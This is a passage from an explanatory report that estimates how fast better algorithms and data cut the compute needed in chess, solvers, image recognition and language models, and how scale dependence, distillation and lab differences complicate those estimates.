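Besides chess, Thompson and colleagues studied Go, weather forecasts, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power accounted for 49% of the variation in Go and between 73% and 94% in the others. These figures have the same problem as the one for chess, and some rest on very little data. The protein folding analysis uses five models, including AlphaFold 1 and 2, which brought new methods as well as more compute. The oil result comes from BP alone, because the researchers dropped three other companies whose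 data were too sparse or looked unreliable.

In every field studied, each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by a roughly fixed amount. For example, it cut the error of a three-day temperature forecast by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. Steady progress therefore required exponential growth in computing power.

### Image recognition after 2012

To measure progress in AI itself, Hernandez and Brown started from AlexNet, a neural network that won wide attention in 2012 for classifying photographs. They retrained a series of later networks and counted the operations each needed in training to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, which means the compute required had halved every 16 months. EfficientNet-b0 made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half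 as many operations. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made hardware only 11 times more efficient.

The 44× figure depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30×. Hernandez and Brown nevertheless think 44× understates overall algorithmic progress, because it only covers gains on a task AlexNet could already do. It leaves out how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, which might be astronomical. Progress was also faster in machine translation, where the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years.

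They then combined their result with the growth of the largest AI experiments. Between 2012 and 2018, training compute grew 300,000× and algorithms became 25× more efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million×. If chips improved at the rate of Moore's law, or 8× in six years, they account for 13% of that growth by the logarithm rule. Algorithms account for 20%, and the remaining two-thirds came from spending more and using more chips at once.

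Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a single target by fitting a statistical model to 124 published image classifiers. In their model, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, and algorithmic progress raises both over time. The effective compute term is

*C* = *a* + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

where *a* is a constant. One year of progress adds 0.159 to *C*, the same as multiplying the compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. When they refitted the model to random resamples of the data, algorithms halved the compute required every nine months on average, equivalent to 2.5× a year. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, or from 8× a year down to 1.4×, so the data are compatible with very fast progress and with progress barely faster than that of chips. The central estimate is close to the 3× a year that Genewein and colleagues use for language models,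 but with such a wide interval the agreement means little.

Erdil and Besiroglu also used Shapley values to divide the gain in accuracy between pairs of well-known models.

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Across all the pairs compared, algorithms contributed between 25% and 71% of the progress. They mattered more in the early years, before larger training runs and datasets became more important. "Compute" here includes bigger budgets as well as better chips.

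They also explain why estimates like Hernandez and Brown's depend so much on the target. An old model can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, so the new method seems to save little. The old model may never reach a hard target, which makes the saving look almost unlimited. In their own calculation, the halving time falls from 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy to 0.7 months for 88%.

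### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which can use ever more computing power, above all search and learning, had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had put their own understanding into their programs. This helped at first, but simpler methods overtook these programs once computing became cheap enough.

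A method that can use more compute is itself an algorithmic advance, which is the reply to people who cite the essay as evidence that hardware matters and algorithms don't. For example, Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote to represent successive generations of SAT methods. His version of the older method, a backtracking search, solved 6 formulas on the 1999 computer and 4 on the 2019 one. His version of the newer method, which learns an extra rule from each dead end, went from 31 to 98. The older method gained nothing from twenty years of better hardware until Knuth's program for simplifying formulas was added, after which it went from 4 to 45.

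The history of neural networks is similar. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy applied modern techniques to a digit-reading network from 1989 and cut its errors by more than half, with no extra compute or data. But a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, performed badly when he shrank it to the same scale. Some modern methods would therefore have helped in 1989, but others became useful only once more compute was available.

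So Sutton may well be right about which algorithms win, but we can't use his argument to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms. Thompson and colleagues come close to conceding this when they credit the improvement in weather forecasting to computing power together with the algorithms needed to use it.

### How far the comparison extends to language models

The effect of scale probably carries over to language models. In solvers, chess and textbook algorithms, the same improvement often helped more on larger problems, so a saving measured on a small language model may differ at the frontier. The choice of target should also matter, for the same reason as in image recognition. Selection is another risk, because researchers prefer to measure progress on tasks with clear scores, and developers work hardest on those tasks.

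Other features are specific to the older fields. Results for chess programs and solvers mostly measure how fast a finished program runs, which corresponds to inference, whereas the usual estimates of algorithmic progress in AI concern training. Traditional solvers also need no training data, and Hernandez and Brown could use the same ImageNet photographs for every network, but developers of language models change their data along with their methods.

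Another difference is that much of the growth in compute for the largest language models came from higher spending. When Fichte and colleagues replaced a 1999 computer with a 2019 one, the hardware gain came from one better machine. An even split between algorithms and hardware in the older fields would therefore not carry over to the frontier.

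## How fast do better methods and data cut the compute that language models need?

Developers need several times less compute each year to train a language model to the same level of performance. Almost all estimates agree on this, but their central figures range from below 3× a year to about 60×. Because the reductions compound, after three years the same performance would take 27 times less compute at 3× a year and 1,000 times less at 10× a year.

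The best-known figure, about 3× a year, covers models released up to 2023 and measures only gains in pre-training. Most of the higher figures are based on later models, whose scores also reflect some post-training.

### Two ways to measure the fall

The simpler method is to draw a line through a graph of compute against release date. An analyst picks a level of performance and plots each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line gives the yearly reduction in compute.

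Ho and colleagues tried this as a check on their 2024 study, using three well-known models as targets. The compute needed to match the target halved every 5.9 months for GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019), every 6.9 months for DeepMind's Gopher, and every 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM. These rates equal yearly reductions of 4.1×, 3.3× and 1.7×, so the result depends heavily on the target. Ho and colleagues didn't rely on this method partly for that reason, and partly because few later models both matched a target and had a known training compute.

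This kind of line measures catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute developers need to repeat something a model has already done. It can't directly measure what better methods add at the frontier, because nobody has trained an outdated design with a modern amount of compute.

The other approach, which Erdil and Besiroglu used for image recognition, is to fit an equation that relates a model's score to its compute and release date. This uses all the models, including those that set no record, and can estimate how an old method would have done with more compute. But the analyst has to assume a particular relationship between score, compute and time, and the estimate may be badly wrong if that assumption is wrong.

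### The estimate for 2012–2023

Ho and colleagues collected results for about 400 language models on three standard collections of English text, two of them from Wikipedia, and had enough information to use 231 of the models. The score is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts each next token, so lower is better. A loss of 3 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

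They started from a scaling law published in 2022, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, *N*, and the number of tokens in its training data, *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

*E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that these gains compound at constant rates, *g* and *h*. Under these assumptions, after *t* years of progress, a model with *N* parameters performs like an older one with *N* × e^(*gt*) parameters, and *D* tokens have the effect of *D* × e^(*ht*) tokens. They substituted these values into the equation and dropped *E*, which they couldn't estimate well and which made little difference.

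Their central estimates imply that *g* is about 0.06 and *h* about 0.90. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two rates add, and effective compute grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss therefore halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues report a slightly shorter median halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year.

The split between *g* and *h* is uncertain, although the fitted values attribute nearly all the progress to better use of data. Neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to random resamples of the models, a higher value of one went with a lower value of the other, and only their sum was fairly stable. According to Epoch AI's 2026 review, small changes to the set-up could attribute most of the progress to better use of parameters instead.

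The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to cutting the compute needed by 6.3× to 1.8× a year. This matches the 2–6× a year that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes from a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues also compared about 90 versions of their equation, and the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months. A recalculation with updated data left the central estimate at about 3× a year but widened the interval to 1.5–64×.

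The estimate excludes post-training, as well as tools and prompting that improve a finished model. It includes some of the benefit of letting models read longer passages. By a rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer passages may have been 10–60% as large as the reduction from all measured algorithmic progress.

### How much came from compute

Ho and colleagues calculate that between 2014 and 2023, better methods had the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 22,000, while developers increased actual training compute about a million times. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplied 58% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms 42%. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, since no pair of models in the data shows a saving close to that large.

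Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the improvement in predicted scores, which gave algorithms less credit.

| Comparison | More parameters and data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

A recurrent network reads text one token at a time, and an LSTM is a recurrent network with a better memory. The dates are those in the dataset. Across all the pairs studied, algorithms contributed 5–40%, and larger models and datasets contributed the rest.

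Algorithms contributed a smaller share of progress over time. Ho and colleagues split the data at different years between 2016 and 2020 and found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after any of them. They think the share more likely fell because spending on compute grew faster.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure of what a modern model can do. Benchmarks for mathematics or programming are more informative, but they often become too easy within a year or two, so few cover a long enough period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale.

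The method gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, much as chess ratings can apply to both players and puzzles. (This *D* has nothing to do with the amount of data in the earlier equation.) Each benchmark also has a slope, *s*, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

This is an S-shaped curve. Very weak models score near 0%, very strong ones near 100%, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

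The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so their predicted WinoGrande scores are 83% and 93%. The test is too easy to separate them well. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, they would score 3% and 65%.

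A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models. Two models with no tests in common can still be compared through other models that were scored on both models' tests. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute, so it doesn't force capabilities to rise over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same approach with newer data and a different scale.

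To measure algorithmic progress, the researchers related capability to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of a model's methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta trained the models in each family at different sizes but with the same recipe, so differences in capability within a family should come mostly from compute. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

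Fixing *k* gives a value of *b* for each model, and among frontier models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year of that improvement with an old recipe would take about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)), which is the paper's main estimate. The overall capability of frontier models rose by about 0.55 units a year, so algorithms accounted for roughly 54% of it.

That is more than the 42% for 2014–2023, but the estimate of *k* is too uncertain to show that the balance has changed. The first LLaMA family gives a reduction of 5× a year, LLaMA 2 gives 4× and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. The estimate of *k* is based on only twelve models, four from each family.

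### The estimates side by side

The researchers also tried other ways of estimating the rate from the same data. When they estimated *k* from all models instead of three families, the yearly reduction fell to 2.7×. This is probably too low, because newer models had both more compute and better methods, so the estimate attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20×, although it has similar trouble separating their effects. Drawing lines gave a median of 10×.

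Scher (2025) also used lines, for thresholds on an index of ten benchmarks, and found much faster catch-up progress among models from 2023–2025. The median line gave 16× a year, and a weighted average gave about 60×. Epoch AI's review includes this analysis and a statistical model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), which gave 3× a year. The review's author, who also worked on the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, guesses 10× a year when all training compute is counted.

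A more recent estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is lower, at 2.5× a year. It pools four results that measure different things: the price of running open-weight models, pre-training efficiency (the estimate by Ho and colleagues), progress in image recognition, and only those language-model improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. The last result is 1.1× a year, which lowers the average.

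| Estimate | Method | Reduction in compute per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Equation | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | Equation, *k* from LLaMA families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Same data | Equation, *k* from all models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× (95%) |
| Same data | Ordinary regression | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| Same data | Lines | 10× (median) | 2–400× |
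| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| Scher | Lines | 16× (median) to 60× (weighted average) | |
| Scher's overall guess | Judgement | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI review | Author's judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four results | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

The higher figures for recent models don't show that progress has accelerated, because they mostly come from different methods and include some gains from post-training. The estimates also share much of their data, so they aren't independent. The evidence for a severalfold reduction in compute each year is stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

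The choice of rate still greatly affects how much of the growth is attributed to algorithms. In the earlier breakdown of growth at the frontier, which used figures from Genewein and colleagues, algorithmic progress of 3× a year accounted for 45% of the growth in effective compute. That share would be 34% at 2× a year and 64% at 10×.

### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Two OpenAI models illustrate these rates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model released in 2025. Yet the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 16,000 questions on academic and professional subjects.

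To turn the better score into a yearly rate, we need to know how much compute GPT-3's methods would have required to match it. Epoch AI estimated this from the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among GPT models that don't use reasoning. Its estimate implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by 2–5× a year, which compounds to between 32× and about 3,100× over five years.

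Because the two models used similar amounts of training compute, the extra performance must have come from something else. But gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so it also uses more inference compute to answer each question. The later GPT models in the comparison presumably had better methods than GPT-3. If so, the line through them overstates the benefit of extra compute and understates the gain from better methods and data. One pair of models and one benchmark can't establish the rate of progress, but this fairly direct comparison agrees with the statistical estimates that progress is fast.

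### Few models and missing compute

Trend lines are especially unreliable because each is fitted to only a few models. In the Rosetta Stone analysis, the yearly reduction in required compute ranged from 2× to 400× depending on the level of capability, and one of Scher's thresholds gave about 30,000×.

An extreme case shows how this happens. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly, with about a fifth of the estimated training compute. The gap reflects how much compute each company used, not a fivefold improvement in methods in a month. If we treated it as a month of progress and extended it for a year, we would calculate a reduction of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

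Errors in the compute estimates cause a similar problem, because a line follows the models that appear to have used the least compute. If an analyst underestimates a model's compute, the model can appear to set a new record and make the line steeper. An overestimate usually distorts the line less, because a model that seems inefficient won't set a record unless it is the first to reach a given level.

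Efficiency gains from post-training are even harder to measure. Developers may use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training, but there is little public information about how much. If an estimate includes the resulting improvement in a model's score but leaves out some of that compute, the model looks more efficient than it is. Epoch AI knows of no dataset good enough to give a reliable trend for these gains.

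### Training for the test

Developers can also train models for the kinds of questions that appear in benchmarks. Scores would then rise faster than the models' usefulness, and analysts would overestimate algorithmic progress.

The Rosetta Stone paper tested whether developers train heavily for the benchmarks they advertise by dividing recent benchmarks into two groups. Leading developers had publicly reported results on the nine benchmarks in the first group but on none of the ten in the second. Heavy training for advertised benchmarks should have made their models look more capable on the first group. The models did look more capable there, but only by 0.12 units, less than three months of progress at the frontier, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

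This is reassuring about training for particular benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about training for whole types of task. A developer who concentrates on competition mathematics, for example, may raise scores on advertised and unadvertised tests alike without making the model much better at messier work. The Epoch AI review argues that this should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

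### Laboratories are not equally good

Parker Whitfill raises a more serious objection. The equation of Ho and colleagues assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. But some have better methods than others, and if those developers also use more compute, the equation will attribute to compute an advantage that comes from their methods.

Suppose that each doubling of compute adds one point to a model's score. Laboratory A uses four times as much compute as laboratory B, which adds two points, and has better methods, which add one more. An analyst who assumes that the two laboratories have equally good methods will attribute all three points to the two doublings of compute and estimate that each doubling adds 1.5 points.

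The next year, both laboratories double their compute, which adds one point to their scores, and improve their methods, which adds two. The analyst thinks a doubling of compute is worth 1.5 points, so he or she credits 1.5 of the three points to compute and the other 1.5 to methods, and estimates an algorithmic gain of 2× a year. The true gain is 4×, because the two points from better methods equal two doublings of compute.

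The error can also go the other way. If laboratory A has methods that are one point worse and makes up for them with compute, its lead is only one point. The analyst then estimates that each doubling of compute adds half a point and credits the remaining 2.5 points to methods. Better methods therefore appear to be worth five doublings of compute, or 32×, a year.

Whitfill argues that the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated. If this means a halving time nine times as long, the compute needed would fall by only about 1.1× a year. In the Epoch AI review, a researcher who worked on the original estimate calls the objection potentially devastating.

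*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developer-specific technologies make the compute needed to reach a given capability vary by up to 61×. If efficiency improves 3× a year, that gap would equal almost four years of progress. The paper also finds that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency by only 7.5×, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000×.

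Estimating *k* within a LLaMA family partly avoids Whitfill's objection, since Meta made all the models with the same methods. But the calculation applies Meta's *k* to every other developer. The result will also be wrong if some methods benefit more from extra compute than others, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

### Better data can look like a better algorithm

A rate of 10× a year is hard to explain by new algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, are almost six years apart, so that rate implies that the later model is about a million times more efficient. In its review, Epoch AI doubts that the differences between their designs could account for so large a gain.

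Better data is probably a large part of the explanation. Early developers trained on web text with relatively little selection. Developers now remove poor material, adjust the proportions of different subjects and add examples of the tasks they want a model to do. They also use synthetic data, meaning training material written by an AI model. Beren Millidge, whose argument the review finds persuasive, points to the effort companies put into data. Surge AI, a training-data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

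The usual estimates can't separate better data from better algorithms. If a developer gets the same result from half as many tokens, it may have found an algorithm that learns twice as much from each token, or it may have kept the old algorithm and removed the less useful half of the text. The two cases are identical in Ho and colleagues' equation because both raise the effective amount of data.

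Compute savings from better algorithms and better data may develop differently, though. A new algorithm costs little to reuse, whereas a company may have to pay for new data in every subject its model should learn. Data prepared for one skill may also do little for others, so a large saving on a mathematics benchmark doesn't imply an equal saving on other tasks.

### Who pays for the larger model?

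Distillation creates a further problem, because part of the compute behind a distilled model went into training the larger model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

DistilBERT took 33 times less compute to train than BERT for roughly the same performance, if we count only the smaller model. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, so a developer starting with neither would have to train both. If BERT took 100 units of compute and DistilBERT 3, that developer would need 103 units, slightly more than for BERT alone. If ten developers each distilled a small model from one copy of BERT, they would need 130 units in total, or 13 each. Training ten BERTs would take about 7.7 times as much. These figures leave out the compute needed to run BERT while the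 smaller models learned from it.

When a larger model writes synthetic training data, analysts usually count only the compute used in the final training run. They leave out the compute used to train the larger model and produce the data, so the result looks like a big gain in efficiency.

A company that can already use a large model's outputs may need only 3 units, so the smaller figure is a reasonable guide to how much compute it needs to copy an existing capability. An estimate of progress at the frontier has to include the larger model's compute as well.

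The Rosetta Stone paper therefore left distilled models out of its main estimate. Including them made the yearly reduction in compute about 5× instead of 6×, so distilled models don't seem to explain the high rate. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because developers often don't disclose how they trained a model, and some models in the main estimate may also have learned from larger ones. According to the paper, this is possible even for OpenAI's o3, which was at the frontier when it came out.

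## Do algorithmic gains depend on growing compute?

The largest algorithmic gains in language models probably depended on growing compute. Many smaller improvements helped at every scale, but together they reduced the compute needed by only a factor of a few. The main evidence is an extrapolation from very small models, so we know the direction of the effect much better than its size.

If a method's benefit grows with compute, measured efficiency may rise every year because compute budgets are growing rather than because developers keep finding new ideas. Algorithmic progress would then also slow if developers could no longer afford larger training runs.

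### How a gain can grow with compute

Extra compute can lower a language model's loss only down to a floor. The part above the floor is the reducible error, which usually falls as a power of training compute, *C*. Suppose it is *aC*^(−α) for an old method and *bC*^(−β) for a new one. If the new method needs only *C*/*f* operations to match the old one, then

*aC*^(−α) = *b*(*C*/*f*)^(−β)

and solving for the compute-equivalent gain, *f*, gives

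*f* = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) × *C*^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, *C* drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. For example, if α is 0.05 and β is 0.1, the gain is proportional to the square root of *C*, so it becomes ten times as large when compute grows a hundredfold. If β is smaller than α, the gain shrinks as compute grows.

A method with a larger β can be worse than the old one at low compute, so researchers who test it only in small experiments may reject it even if it would work very well at the frontier.

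### Many small improvements

Gundlach and colleagues first used ablations to look for the sources of progress. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters. The team started from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers within a steady range. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, gave 1.67×. A newer way to encode the order of the tokens gave 1.44×, and a newer formula for the network's individual units gave 1.17×. Changing the schedule that sets the size of each weight adjustment made less than a 5% difference.

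Four changes made since 2017 account for much of the overlap between improvements. Multiplying their separate gains predicts a 3.55× gain, but the four together gave only 1.33×. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together, so we would overestimate the modern engine's contribution.

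The four changes also had nearly the same benefit at every scale tested. The fitted exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.089 for a 2017-style one.

### From LSTMs to transformers

LSTMs, a leading design for language models before 2017, process text one token at a time. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compare the tokens in a passage directly with one another, and can process the whole passage in parallel during training.

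Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. After they subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, the best results followed these curves:

- LSTM: 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)
- 2017-style transformer: 74.9 × *C*^(−0.089)

The transformer's advantage grows with compute because its exponent is larger. The table shows how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a given transformer, as estimated from these curves.

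| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need, relative to the transformer |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 14× |
| 10¹⁷ | 29× |
| 10¹⁸ | 62× |
| 10²⁰ | 280× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 1,400× |

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain. The last row uses the compute budget of a typical notable model in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues give a gain of 1,309× for that budget, which differs from the figure in the table because the published exponents are rounded.

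The table starts from the transformer's compute, as their multipliers appear to, whereas *C* in the formula for *f* is the old method's compute. The same two curves give very different multipliers depending on this choice. A transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations using about 230 times less compute, but an LSTM would need 1,400 times more compute to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations.

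### Dividing a budget between parameters and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. By their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase parameters and tokens in about equal proportion. People call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind trained to test it.

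Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla rule was correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule instead. By their formula, the two rules are almost equally good at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Switching to Chinchilla cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. This gain also depends on scale, because Kaplan's rule moves further from the best allocation as the budget grows. We can't tell from this calculation how much compute the switch saved historically, since we don't know which rule many developers followed.

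Together with the smaller improvements, these two changes give the following reconstruction of progress up to 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's allocation | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements treated as independent of scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The 2.6× for other improvements includes 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took that figure from other research. They left out better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens because estimates of their effects were too uncertain.

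The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. Better data and many small improvements that nobody has measured could each explain some of the gap. Even if the whole gap were independent of scale, the two scale-dependent changes would account for just under three-quarters of the logarithmic gain.

### Progress without new inventions

Suppose that training budgets grow 4.1× a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models, and that everyone keeps using the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer. Algorithmic efficiency measured against an LSTM would appear to grow by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with compute. By the logarithm rule, algorithms would account for 26% of the growth in effective compute, even though the algorithms had not changed. If the baseline were an ordinary transformer instead, the gain would stay at 2× and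 algorithms would account for none of the further growth.

Both measurements are correct. The comparison with LSTMs shows how valuable an old invention has become, but to find out whether researchers are still making useful discoveries, we would have to compare new methods with the best recent ones at the same compute.

Scale dependence also means that small developers have gained less from algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate total algorithmic progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP to be perhaps 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give in ten years. For someone training very small models, hardware may have improved more than algorithms over the past decade.

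### Can such small experiments predict the frontier?

The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The reconstruction's 2023 budget is about 130,000 times larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises the extrapolation across this gap, and points out that the dependence of algorithmic gains on scale might itself change with scale.

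The total gain is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied this difference by 25% in each direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860× if they held the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17× to 2.16 million× if they didn't. Scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every case, so this finding is more reliable than any particular total.

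Revisions to the paper have also altered the total a lot while hardly moving the share of the gain that comes from the two changes. In the abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930× for the same period, about twice the latest figure. An earlier summary from MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that carried out the research, extrapolated to 2025 budgets and put the two changes' share at 91%.

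The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design and confirmed that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs. But better settings might give LSTMs a larger exponent, which would shrink the transformer's advantage. On the other hand, all the models trained on passages of only 128 tokens. Longer passages would probably favour transformers, since attention can connect distant words directly.

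Kaplan's rule shows how such an extrapolation can fail. Later studies traced its error partly to the small size of the models and partly to leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Gundlach and colleagues include these parameters, but they make up about 19 million of the 20.5 million in their largest LSTM, whereas most parameters in a frontier model do not represent the vocabulary.

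Results from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer offer a partial check. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses that paper's translation tests to compare the transformer with the best earlier systems. A transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as a rival trained with 23 times more compute. A larger one, trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, performed similarly to a group of models that had used 52 times more. The fitted curves predict compute ratios of about 90 and 175 for these budgets.

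The curves give gains three to four times as large as the translation results, although the first translation result is only a lower bound and the competing models were not all LSTMs. This is reasonable agreement for the first two orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. We have no similar check for the remaining three.

### Which advances need a large budget?

Sanderson and colleagues divide algorithmic advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help about equally at any scale, whereas compute-dependent ones give most of their benefit at high compute. The researchers classify the transformer (a gain of 20–50×) and mixture-of-experts models (7–11×) as compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods they studied had gains of no more than about 1.7×.

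The upper figure for mixture-of-experts models is doubtful. It comes from comparing the chip time used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so it includes the effects of every other difference between the two models. The 7× figure comes from a better-controlled comparison.

They then tested several methods on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. A gain below 1 means the method needed more compute than the baseline.

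| Method | Classification | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Layer normalisation keeps the values inside the network stable, and rotary position encoding represents the order of the tokens. FlashAttention saves time by using the chip's memory better, but it barely reduces the number of operations. Multi-query attention saves memory when a trained model generates text. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

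The compute-dependent methods improved with scale, as Sanderson and colleagues expected, but neither reached break-even. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is harder to reconcile with their name. If that trend continued, these methods would do little for large models, but the two sizes tested are too close together to show whether it would.

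The gain from mixture-of-experts models may depend more on scale than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a 7× gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute. If we keep the 2× gain from the reconstruction and only reclassify it as scale-dependent, the scale-dependent share rises from 88% to about 97%.

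### Better data may work the other way

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) directly compared the contributions of data and model design. Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They judged the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because losses on different collections can't be compared.

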